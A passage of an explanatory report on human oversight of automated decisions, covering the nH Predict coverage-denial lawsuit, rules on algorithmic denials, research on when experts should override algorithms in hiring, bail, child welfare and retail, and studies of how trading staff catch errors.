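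UnitedHealth denies the allegations. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool that helps patients and staff plan care. The company's care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve coverage but may not deny it. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director, a physician who reviews that patient's clinical information and decides. naviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

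Both accounts could be partly true. Suppose a physician reads every file before denying coverage, but coordinators have to stay close to the predicted number of days. A coordinator who would otherwise have approved another week might refer the case to the physician instead. The physician would then make every denial, as the company says, but the prediction would affect which cases were referred. The physician would also know that the coordinator had not approved the care, which might make a denial seem more reasonable.

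The court has not yet decided which account is right. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025) quotes his reasoning that UnitedHealth promised members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the question is whether it kept that promise when it allegedly used AI.

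UnitedHealth wanted the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to consider first only whether the company had used nH Predict in place of physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases, but the court refused. Its March 2026 *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how the tool works, whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, how the company evaluated and paid care coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did. These records could show whether physicians deferred to the tool in decisions they signed. But UnitedHealth does not have to produce the program's source code, rules or data, so the case may show more about how people used the predictions than about how accurate they were.

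The same order cites a 2024 US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That is consistent with the families' account. However, the insurer brought in a new company, with its own staff and procedures, at the same time as the software, so the increase doesn't show how much the software contributed.

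On 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October. UnitedHealth had asked to add a defence based on the rates it files with regulators, a request that the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) opposed as far too late. The families argue that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review process they were paying for. Three days after the ruling, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the allegations and argued that the court should not let the families sue on behalf of other members. Georgetown Law's case tracker lists another scheduling order on 18 September. By October 2026,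 the court had neither decided whether the case could proceed as a class action nor found that nH Predict determined anyone's coverage.

### What the reversal figures can show

News reports often repeat the complaint's claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. As HEALTH CARE un-covered explains, that figure is the share of challenged denials that were later reversed, and the complaint says only about 0.2% of members appeal. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Because the other 99,800 denials would be unreviewed, the true share of wrong denials could in principle be anywhere from 0.18% to nearly 100%.

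According to the newsletter, Medicare Advantage plans reversed 97% of the appealed denials of nursing facility stays that naviHealth had processed. If most appeals had been hopeless, or if the original reviews had been careful, the plans would presumably have upheld more of the denials. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is likely to be higher than the error rate among all denials. Reversals also include mistakes by staff, not just by the program.

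The outcome also depends on who has to challenge the decision. When a Medicare Advantage insurer denies a request for advance approval, the denial stands unless someone challenges it, even if the patient's own doctor is certain that the insurer is wrong. These insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of those denials, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded. About nine denials in ten therefore stood, nearly all of them because nobody appealed.

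### Laws on automated denials

Federal rules that were new when the Lokken suit began bar Medicare Advantage plans from relying on an algorithm instead of a patient's individual circumstances to decide what care is necessary. A physician or another suitable professional must review any denial of care as unnecessary. States have been adding their own limits. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, an account of the case by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, cites California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which lets insurers use software in their reviews but allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) describes a growing body of state legislation that presses health plans to show that AI supports human judgement and doesn't replace it.

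The federal government has adopted a similar safeguard for its own use of AI. WISeR, a Medicare pilot that began in six states in January 2026, uses AI to help review requests for certain treatments before Medicare pays for them. Every recommendation not to pay must come from a licensed clinician. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that the pilot's denial rates are too high, and sued in March for records of how the pilot works.

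Requiring a clinician to make the decision prevents a program from issuing denials alone, but it doesn't prevent the clinician from deferring to the program. A doctor who signs one denial a second complies with a rule that requires only a signature. The requirement to consider individual circumstances is stronger, because the doctor has to look at evidence that a prediction based on other patients may not account for. To enforce it, a regulator would need to know how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they overrule the software and what happens to those who do. The Minnesota court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce some records of this kind, but only after more than two years of litigation.

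### When human control is worth having

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues doubt that a person assigned to check a machine is much of a safeguard. People stay alert when a system makes frequent mistakes, but they stop checking one that is nearly always right. Zerilli and colleagues call this the control problem, and they conclude that the greatest danger comes from systems that are reliable enough for people to trust but not reliable enough to run unsupervised.

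| Tool | Share of answers that are wrong | Share of errors the reviewer misses | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly unreliable | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Usually reliable | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Nearly perfect | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |

The second tool makes a quarter as many errors as the first, but slightly more errors get past the reviewer. The reviewer catches none of the third tool's errors, but this hardly matters because the tool makes so few. An expert who would be wrong 3% of the time working alone would do better only with the third tool.

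Zerilli and colleagues advise against using a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a skilled expert. They prefer to divide a decision into parts, giving some entirely to highly reliable software and leaving the expert real work on the others. They make an exception for obviously imperfect tools that provide information a person couldn't get otherwise, because people will keep questioning those tools. They don't expect a second reviewer to help, since people who share a checking task tend to put in less effort. They are more hopeful about deliberately planting errors to keep reviewers alert, although this works by making the system less reliable.

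They praise a program that New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation was preparing to introduce in 2018. The corporation covers people for injuries and accepts about 96% of some two million claims a year. The program could accept a simple claim, such as one for stitches, but it could not decline any, and it passed the rest to staff. A mistake by the program could cost the corporation money but could not by itself deprive an injured person of cover.

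In the experiments, wrong advice misled radiologists at every level of experience, which supports the claim that expertise is a poor defence against it. The Patriot case is harder to reconcile with the argument, because its operators had seen that the system was unreliable and still followed it. They may have had too little time to do otherwise, in which case seeing a system's faults is not enough to keep a person in control.

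nH Predict exposes a larger gap. Zerilli and colleagues explain deference by what people believe about a machine. If the families' allegations are true, employees followed the predictions because departing from them could cost them their jobs. They could have thought the tool was terrible and still kept to its number of days. Making the tool less reliable would not have made those employees more independent, and planting errors in it would only have produced more bad decisions.

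Even the New Zealand design leaves some room for deference. Staff know that the program didn't accept the claims they receive, and may treat that as a reason to decline them. Zerilli and colleagues suggest that in many cases people perhaps shouldn't see the software's output. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer tools that interrupt experts and prompt them to reflect before accepting an answer. Agreeing would then take some effort too, but these tools won't help a reviewer who has 200 cases to finish by evening.

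The advice to wait for a better-than-human tool also assumes that someone can measure its errors. An insurer that counts only successful appeals will miss the errors that nobody challenged. It could learn more by giving a random sample of past cases, including denials without an appeal, to doctors who have not seen the prediction and have no target to meet.

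## Who is right when experts and machines disagree

An insurer that measured its software's errors in this way would learn how often the software is wrong, but not whether its staff should override it. That depends on how often the staff are right when they disagree with the software.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. An expert then overrides 100 of its answers, correcting 40 errors but changing 60 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. With yes-or-no questions, overrides raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

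The expert in this example has skill. The machine is wrong in 10% of cases, so someone who overrode its answers at random would be right 10% of the time. The expert's overrides are right 40% of the time but still do harm overall. The task also gets harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more right answers to spoil. The table shows what happens as the machine's accuracy changes if the expert keeps overriding 40% of its errors and one in 15 of its right answers.

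| Machine's accuracy alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 53 | 82.7% |
| 90% | 40 | 60 | 88% |
| 98% | 8 | 65 | 92.3% |

Letting this expert override the machine raises accuracy if the machine is less than about 86% accurate and lowers it if the machine is more accurate than that. If a firm upgrades its software without reviewing its override policy, overrides that used to reduce errors could therefore start to increase them.

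Comparing the expert's average accuracy with the machine's doesn't settle the matter either, because knowing when to overrule the machine is a separate skill from answering the questions. An expert who would get only 800 of the 1,000 questions right alone might disagree with the machine in 200 cases and be right in 50 of them. Overriding the machine every time would bring the total down to 800. But if the expert overrides only in the 60 cases where they feel sure, and is right in 40 of those, the total rises to 920. A stronger expert, who would get 920 right alone, can still bring the total down to 890 by overriding the machine in 50 cases and being right in only 20.

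Whether overrides help also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the software checks whether patients are ill, and in all 100 overrides it has cleared a patient but a doctor orders another test. Forty of the patients turn out to be ill and 60 are healthy. Accuracy still falls to 88%. But if a needless test does one unit of harm and a missed illness does five, the overrides prevent 200 units of harm and cause 60.

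In general, if correcting an error brings a benefit *B* and spoiling a right answer does harm *C*, an override is worth making when its chance of being right is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). For the doctor, that threshold is one in six, or about 17%. If a needless intervention were five times as harmful as a missed illness, the doctor would have to be right about 83% of the time.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

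Employers can rarely count corrected and spoiled answers like this, because they see only the results of the decisions they made. A company doesn't find out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so researchers have to look for indirect evidence.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm used their answers to rate them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred. Half of the workers left within 99 days, and the firms paid for their training, so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. After a location adopted the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer, which suggests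 that the ratings contained useful information.

The researchers then looked at managers who hired against the ratings. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. Across 445 managers and about 91,000 hires, managers made on average 22% of the exceptions they could have made with the applicants available. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers. Both figures come from comparing managers at the same location, and the 6% figure also adjusts for the quality and number of applicants.

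Managers may have had good reason to make exceptions in months when the green applicants were unusually weak. To check this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to support a firm conclusion.

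The researchers found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people, which might have been a reason to accept shorter stays. They had figures on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires.

The main gap in the data is the lack of job offers. If a green applicant turned the job down and the manager then hired a yellow one, the records show an exception that the manager never chose to make. The result held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where these false exceptions should be less common. The study is therefore good evidence that many exceptions were mistakes, but it doesn't show that a firm would do best by banning them. The job was also simple, and the managers didn't usually supervise the people they hired. Someone choosing a surgeon or a trader for their own team may know much more that a questionnaire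 would miss.

### Merchants who override a stocking tool

A field experiment can address some of these doubts. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants, the staff who manage what the stores carry, could override a data-driven tool. They randomly divided the stores for each product, so the results can't simply reflect merchants stepping in where sales were already poor.

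The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining ones. One likely reason is that the tool has less sales history to learn from when a product is newer, while a merchant may have heard from suppliers or customers that demand is rising. For an old product, the sales records probably already contain most of what the merchant knows.

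A retailer that looked only at the average effect of overrides might abolish them and lose their benefit on growing products. It would do better to keep overrides for those products and restrict them for the rest. This rule is easier to apply than one based on each merchant's skill, because the retailer can see how old a product is.

### Bail judges, and the few who beat the algorithm

Judging individual experts is harder, especially when their decisions make it impossible to check whether they were right. If a bail judge keeps a defendant in jail until the case ends, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court or committed another crime if released.

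Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. The law there required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. An algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

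Some judges may override the algorithm because they are more lenient, even if they agree with it about who is most dangerous. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released commit misconduct. If the algorithm had released the 80 it ranked safest and only 10 of them would have committed misconduct, the judge did worse by two cases. The researchers could estimate the algorithm's number because the court assigned judges to cases almost at random. Very lenient judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show roughly how all such defendants would behave.

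About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. An estimated 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. Taken literally, these figures mean that the judges detained people who were safer on average than those they released, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

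The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Better and worse judges overrode it at similar rates, so deferring to it more often doesn't explain their success. Luck probably doesn't explain it either, because judges' results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for a court to identify the best ones reliably, so Angelova and colleagues compared a group who probably did worse than the algorithm with a group who had a better chance of beating it.

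Stronger and weaker judges used the information available to the algorithm in almost the same way, but they differed in how they used information it lacked. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact did much to predict risk. They were more likely to release people whose reports contained a warning, such as a threat to others, even though those warnings helped predict misconduct. Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed.

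In a survey, the stronger judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The stronger judges were also more likely to order supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. Some of these measures may have reduced misconduct, so part of the stronger judges' advantage could come from improving defendants' behavior rather than predicting it.

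The results could depend on what counts as a right decision. A judge who cared most about preventing violence might look unskilled on a measure that also includes missed court dates. But the results were similar when the researchers repeated the analysis with several other measures, including one for violent crime alone and one weighted by social cost. About 95% of the judges also did worse than a more sophisticated algorithm that used the same inputs.

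Judges who follow an algorithm more often don't necessarily make better decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to their usual habits.

### Child welfare staff and miscalculated scores

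The experts in Allegheny County, where Eubanks studied caseworkers, seem to have done better. When someone calls the county to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. Since August 2016, a program has given most cases a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home reaches 18, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

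For some time, a technical fault gave the program wrong information, often by recording a zero where a family had a history with public services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the program was introduced.

Workers treated cases with the same displayed score differently, which shows that they weren't following the scores blindly. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the score was too low, but only about 30% otherwise. They also sent high-risk cases for investigation at about the same rate however low the displayed score was.

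The recalculated score is only another prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that a worker was right about the family. But the investigations give the workers' choices some independent support. Among the cases scored 11 to 15 that the workers sent forward, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, and to 15% of the others.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the program flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop. When the flag was an error, they still investigated 57%. This may be partly because needing approval made disagreement more work. In the lower score ranges, they also showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

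The call workers could draw on information and experience that the faulty score did not reflect. They had heard the call, which might include details that were in no database. They could look up the family's records in the county's system, which were correct even when the program had misread them. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without a score. They did not need to realise that the program had a fault, as long as they kept using these other sources. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubted whether workers who started after the program was introduced would do as well.

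This helps explain why the result differs from the bail result. The bail algorithm was working as intended, so a judge could improve on it only by predicting behaviour better. In Allegheny County, the program was missing facts that the worker could see on screen. The study is therefore good evidence that experts can protect against a malfunction, but much weaker evidence that they can improve on a program that works. The researchers also examined ordinary past cases instead of assigning errors at random. Some scores changed on recalculation because staff had learned more about a family since the call, although the researchers think this mattered less than the malfunction.

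### Traders who choose their own robots

In bail and child welfare cases, the right answer is partly an estimate. In the trading-robot experiment by Asparouhova and colleagues, participants could calculate the asset's value, but mispricing did not fall, whether or not they could halt their robots.

Low use of the robots doesn't explain this, since they took part in two-thirds to four-fifths of all transactions. The researchers had expected traders to program them to buy below the asset's true value and sell above it, which would have pulled the price towards that value, but that didn't happen. In the early rounds, the gap between the prices at which people offered to buy and to sell was also wider than in manual trading, so it cost more to trade immediately.

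One possible explanation is that these robots did not assess the price independently. A trader who expected a bubble to keep growing could choose a robot that bought into it, and then see no reason to halt it. An override is most useful when the person and the machine make different mistakes, and here both could make the same one. The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it compared whole markets under different rules and didn't test whether each decision to halt a robot was right.

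### What happens on average when people work with AI

Each of these studies covers one kind of decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. If only performance on the task mattered, it would usually have been better to use the stronger one alone.

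The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that gave people the same kind of help on different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
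| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The difference between the AI's accuracy and the combined accuracy shows the net effect of people's changes to the AI's answers. For every 100 hotel reviews, people introduced four more errors than they corrected. For every 100 birds, the AI made 27 errors, and people corrected 17 more errors than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, people's average accuracy would be a useful but imperfect clue to whether their overrides will help.

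Results also depended on the kind of task. When people had to choose between set options, combinations of human and machine did worse than the better of the two alone. They did better when people were creating something, such as a text or an image, but the gain over the better of the two was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. All the cases in this section, from hiring to bail, are closer to choosing between set options.

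Most of those experiments predate the wide use of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the work using AI agents that find new papers, extract the results and rerun the analysis. By 26 October 2026 it included 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Again, people with AI outperformed people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

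The second figure is less secure than the first. It comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual results. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination of human and AI, because researchers set it against whichever scored higher alone, and a high score in a small experiment is partly luck. Only 30 papers were checked at each stage of the automated process, so some errors may remain. But two analyses of different experiments, on mostly different kinds of AI, produced results in the same direction.

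Newer AI could make the shortfall larger. Experiments take time to pass peer review, so many in the update probably used weaker models than those available by late 2026. If AI outperforms people on more tasks, more tasks will be like the hotel reviews, where people's changes did more harm than good.

The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The first analysis had found only three experiments with such a division planned in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The new result is only an association, since these experiments may differ from the rest in other ways. But it fits Zerilli and colleagues' advice to divide decisions this way, which leaves fewer answers that depend on a person overruling the machine.

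## What human skill contributes on a trading floor

A firm dividing work between people and software needs to know what its people contribute. Staff on a trading floor choose trades, but they also notice when a price looks wrong, ask a colleague about it and correct the mistake before it costs money. Catching these mistakes depends on non-technical skills, which airlines have trained and assessed in their crews for decades.

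Leaver and Reader (2016), in *Non-technical skills for managing risk and performance in financial trading*, reviewed the evidence on these skills among traders. The review's date varies because its online identifier contains 2014, its copyright is from 2015, and the journal printed it in 2016.

### Four skills in twenty studies

The review covers real trading, since people's answers to hypothetical financial questions are a poor guide to what they do in live markets. *Human Factors in Financial Trading* (Leaver, 2017), a doctoral thesis that includes a version of the review, describes a search that began with 652 records. Checking titles and abstracts cut these to 67, and 20 met all the criteria, though the published abstract gives the number as 19. The studies provide less separate evidence than their number suggests, because four drew on the same interviews with 118 traders and 10 managers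 at four banks, and two concerned the 1995 collapse of Barings Bank.

Eight studies dealt with situation awareness. Traders build it from screens, spreadsheets, their own trading records and the people around them. Beunza and Stark observed a Wall Street trading room of 160 people and found that its layout helped traders develop a sense of the market. Routine can weaken this awareness, because people stop looking for problems in a task they repeat every day. Erratic trading by others can also weaken it, because it moves prices without giving any information about what an asset is worth.

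The 15 studies of decision making are less favorable to human skill. Experienced traders look for patterns they have seen before and rely on intuition when time is short. But Lo, Repin and Steenbarger found that day traders with extreme emotional reactions performed worse. Fenton-O'Creevy and colleagues surveyed 107 traders at British investment banks and found that they tended to overestimate their control over their results. Shefrin and Statman found that investors sold winners too early and held on to losers too long. Hartzmark examined official records of large futures traders and found that their profits came from luck rather than consistent skill. These studies give a firm little reason to insist that people choose the trades.

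The case for people is stronger in the eight studies that covered teamwork. Several stress the importance of separating roles. A bank is safer if the person who makes a trade doesn't also settle it (exchange the money and the product), because someone who does both can hide a loss. The review also warns that relying heavily on automation can weaken coordination, for example when people stop telling each other about risks.

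Ten studies covered leadership. Willman and colleagues found that managers watched traders closely when the traders were losing money and gave them more freedom when they were making it. This makes sense if the profits are real, but a trader hiding losses also appears to be doing well. At Barings, staff feared the consequences of reporting errors, so managers missed warning signs.

The review found a qualitative association between these skills and performance, but it can't show how much better a desk would perform if its teamwork improved. Many of the original researchers weren't studying non-technical skills, and Leaver and Reader sorted their findings under the four headings afterwards.

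### JPMorgan's losses in 2012

The review uses JPMorgan Chase as an example of how these skills can fail together. The bank lost billions of dollars in 2012 on credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower fails to repay a debt. The version in Leaver's thesis describes the main events, based on a US Senate subcommittee's report.

From January, software problems prevented many traders from getting accurate prices, so they set prices from their own experience instead of using the prices the market agreed on. This distorted the recorded value of their positions, and decisions based on those records relied on wrong figures.

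Suppose a desk paid $100 million for contracts that are now worth $95 million and records them at $98 million. The real loss is $5 million, but the recorded loss is $2 million. If managers step in when a loss reaches $4 million, they won't step in here because the recorded price is too high.

People had other chances to stop the losses. The traders repeatedly broke their trading limits and built up positions too large to close quickly, but their managers didn't discipline them. The risk control team didn't understand the danger and couldn't agree on whether to act. In April, when the losses were already large, senior managers didn't curb the trading. In May, the bank failed to give regulators full information.

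A hard block on position size might have stopped the traders when their managers didn't. A block based on losses would have been less reliable, because it could have used the same distorted prices. The review calls the case rogue trading, but that label fits poorly because managers repeatedly let traders break the limits.

### A log of everyday errors

Researchers need records of ordinary errors to learn how common such weaknesses are and how often someone notices a mistake in time, because a single famous disaster can't show either. While working at a commodity trading company in 2012, Leaver proposed a way to collect these records. It became the Financial Incident Analysis System (FINANS), modelled partly on the system American pilots use to report safety problems.

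Staff report incidents voluntarily on a web page and can remain anonymous. They enter when the incident began, whether it is resolved, which teams caused and noticed it, and what kind of risk it involved, such as a missing deal or a wrong price. They also describe what happened in their own words. An incident is anything that caused, or could have caused, a loss or an unwanted risk. It counts as a near miss if someone or something corrected the error in time, and as a failure if not.

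In one example from the thesis, an analyst in the middle office, which checks the traders' risks and results, found a £93,000 gap between the firm's database and a separate manual check. The cause was an old deal whose estimated value had changed overnight, which should have been impossible. The analyst asked the team that ran the trading systems and learned that the software had crashed, deleted some of the deal's settings, and then gone back to an out-of-date version. Entering the right settings removed the apparent loss.

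After staff report an incident, a coder decides what contributed to it, choosing one or more of six categories: situation awareness, decision making, teamwork, leadership, slips and lapses, and problems with the human-computer interface. A slip might be typing an extra digit, which traders call "fat fingers", and a lapse might be forgetting a step in a procedure. Interface problems include badly maintained software and staff who don't know how to use a tool. Each category has finer subdivisions.

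Leaver and Reader (2016), in *Human factors in financial trading*, tested whether different people would code the same incident in the same way. They trained 19 of the firm's trading staff for an hour and a half and had them code 20 incidents. To measure agreement they used kappa, which allows for the agreement that coders would reach by guessing:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

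For example, if two coders agree on 75% of incidents and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.25/0.5, or 0.5. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

The staff reached 0.84 on the six broad categories but only 0.45 on the subdivisions, so the broad results are more trustworthy than the detailed ones. Even 0.84 may be a little too high, because Leaver and Reader chose incidents in which at least one category was evident, and everyday reports may be less clear.

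### What went wrong in 750 incidents

Between January 2013 and January 2015, staff reported 750 incidents, roughly one a day and about 1% of the firm's trades. The true rate was probably higher, because people can report only the errors they notice and may prefer not to report their own.

Slips and lapses contributed to 61% of the incidents, poor situation awareness to 51% and poor teamwork to 40%. These figures add up to more than 100% because one incident can belong to several categories. Suppose a distracted trader enters the price where the volume should go, and a colleague who should have checked the entry thinks someone else is checking it. Someone classifying that incident could reasonably put it in all three categories.

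Interface problems contributed to 23% of the incidents, leadership problems to 14% and decision-making problems to less than 4%. The 750 incidents received 1,435 labels, nearly two each, so the percentages show how often each problem was present rather than its share of the blame.

About 70% of the incidents were near misses. Slips on their own were usually near misses, while incidents that combined poor teamwork with poor situation awareness were more likely to end in failure. This makes sense, because a colleague can easily see an extra zero, but a misunderstanding between two teams may leave nobody aware of the error. However, the coders knew how each incident had ended, so they may have been quicker to conclude that the team should have caught an error if it had caused a loss.

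Decision making dominates the review but hardly appears in the incident reports. Leaver and Reader suggest that staff may struggle to monitor their own decisions, and that incident reports may be a poor way to study decision making. A trader who follows every procedure and buys a bad investment may also see nothing to report, since the firm just records a loss. FINANS is therefore much better at finding mistakes in how trades are carried out than in how they are chosen.

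### Who caught the errors

Counting causes shows how people contribute to errors but not how they prevent losses. *Near misses in financial trading* (Leaver, Griffiths and Reader, 2018) used FINANS to study both, coding 1,000 near misses for what caused each error and what caught it. The thesis gives the period as January 2014 to January 2016.

| Category | Helped cause the error | Helped catch it |
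|---|---|---|
| Slips and lapses | 52% | 0.2% |
| Human-computer interface | 21% | 15% |
| Teamwork | 21% | 65% |
| Situation awareness | 13% | 46% |
| Leadership | 11% | 2% |
| Decision making | 1% | 1% |

The interface category in the last column means that the software detected the error or that its tools helped someone find it. According to Leaver's thesis, the software's own detection played a part in 84 of the 1,000 near misses, while teamwork, situation awareness or both played a part in 898. The most common form of teamwork was doing an assigned job, such as checking a trade before processing it. The most common form of situation awareness was gathering information, as the analyst did when the old deal's value changed.

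Leaver and colleagues call these two skills a "last line" of defence because staff most often used them to catch errors, whatever the cause. The thesis is too narrow in applying the phrase to financial traders, since it also reports that errors often start with traders and that support staff in the middle and back offices often catch them. A firm could therefore keep much of this defence after replacing many of its traders with algorithms, but cutting support staff could remove it even if every trader stayed.

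Teamwork and situation awareness appeared together less often than chance would predict, although the thesis describes them as working in concert. Of 1,000 cases, teamwork helped to catch the error in 646 and situation awareness in 460. If the two skills were unrelated, they would appear together in about 297 cases (0.646 × 0.460 × 1,000), but they did so in only 208. The association is negative and statistically significant, so one skill was often enough without the other. Part of this may come from the coding, because a coder who has found one explanation for a catch may not look for a second.

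The thesis also says that staff averted 96% of errors, because 1,000 of the 1,042 reports described near misses. But the researchers selected reports partly because they described near misses, so the 96% can't be the share of all errors that staff caught. The 70% from the earlier study is a better guide, though it too leaves out errors that nobody noticed or reported.

The comparison between people and software is also uneven, because the reports may leave out errors that software catches. If a program rejects an impossible price as soon as a trader types it, the trader may just correct it and never file a report. Coders also agreed only moderately about what had caught an error, with a kappa of 0.50 for teamwork and 0.55 for situation awareness. The finding that people often catch errors is therefore much more reliable than the exact percentages.

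### What automation could take away

These results give firms a reason to be careful about which jobs they automate. Leaver warns that automating the daily calculation of profit and loss could remove a chance to spot errors. In the £93,000 case, the analyst noticed the problem because a manual check gave a different figure. A program with its own source of data could have found the discrepancy too, but someone would still have had to work out why an old deal had changed.

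Moving staff can also weaken this protection. Trading firms increasingly put their risk control teams in one central location, away from many of the traders, but the near misses often depended on the two groups working together. The thesis recommends giving the two groups at least a live video link or shared chat rooms. Automation could similarly separate people from the work. In Li's model of trend-following trading, the machine performs every necessary step of a routine trade, so staff would have fewer chances to come across an odd figure.

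But people caused many of the errors that other people caught. Typing mistakes ("fat fingers") contributed to 343 of the 1,000 near misses, and an algorithm doesn't make them. A system that makes few enough errors can do better than people who check each other's work, even if nobody catches its errors, although a single bug that affects 100 orders could do more harm than many typing mistakes. Human checks also take time. A log entry in *AllPath* (2026), an account of an AI trading agent, records approval delays of about 20 to 120 minutes, during which prices moved past the levels that had prompted the trades.

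The FINANS studies can't show which effect is larger, because they don't compare different degrees of automation. They also cover only one energy trading firm, where one of the researchers worked. Its trading floor is organised much like those of other trading companies, but a bank with different software or a harsher attitude to mistakes might produce quite different reports.

A firm could test this more directly by automating a check on some randomly chosen desks and leaving people to do it on others. It could then plant harmless errors and count how many got through. The test would have to last long enough for skills to fade, and include new staff who had never done the check by hand.

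## Four trading incidents, step by step

Investigations of real incidents can show what happens when a large mistake reaches the market, which a planted error can't do because it has to be harmless. The investigations leave out most errors that a colleague caught in time, but the best ones record minute by minute what the machines did and what the staff saw.

### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

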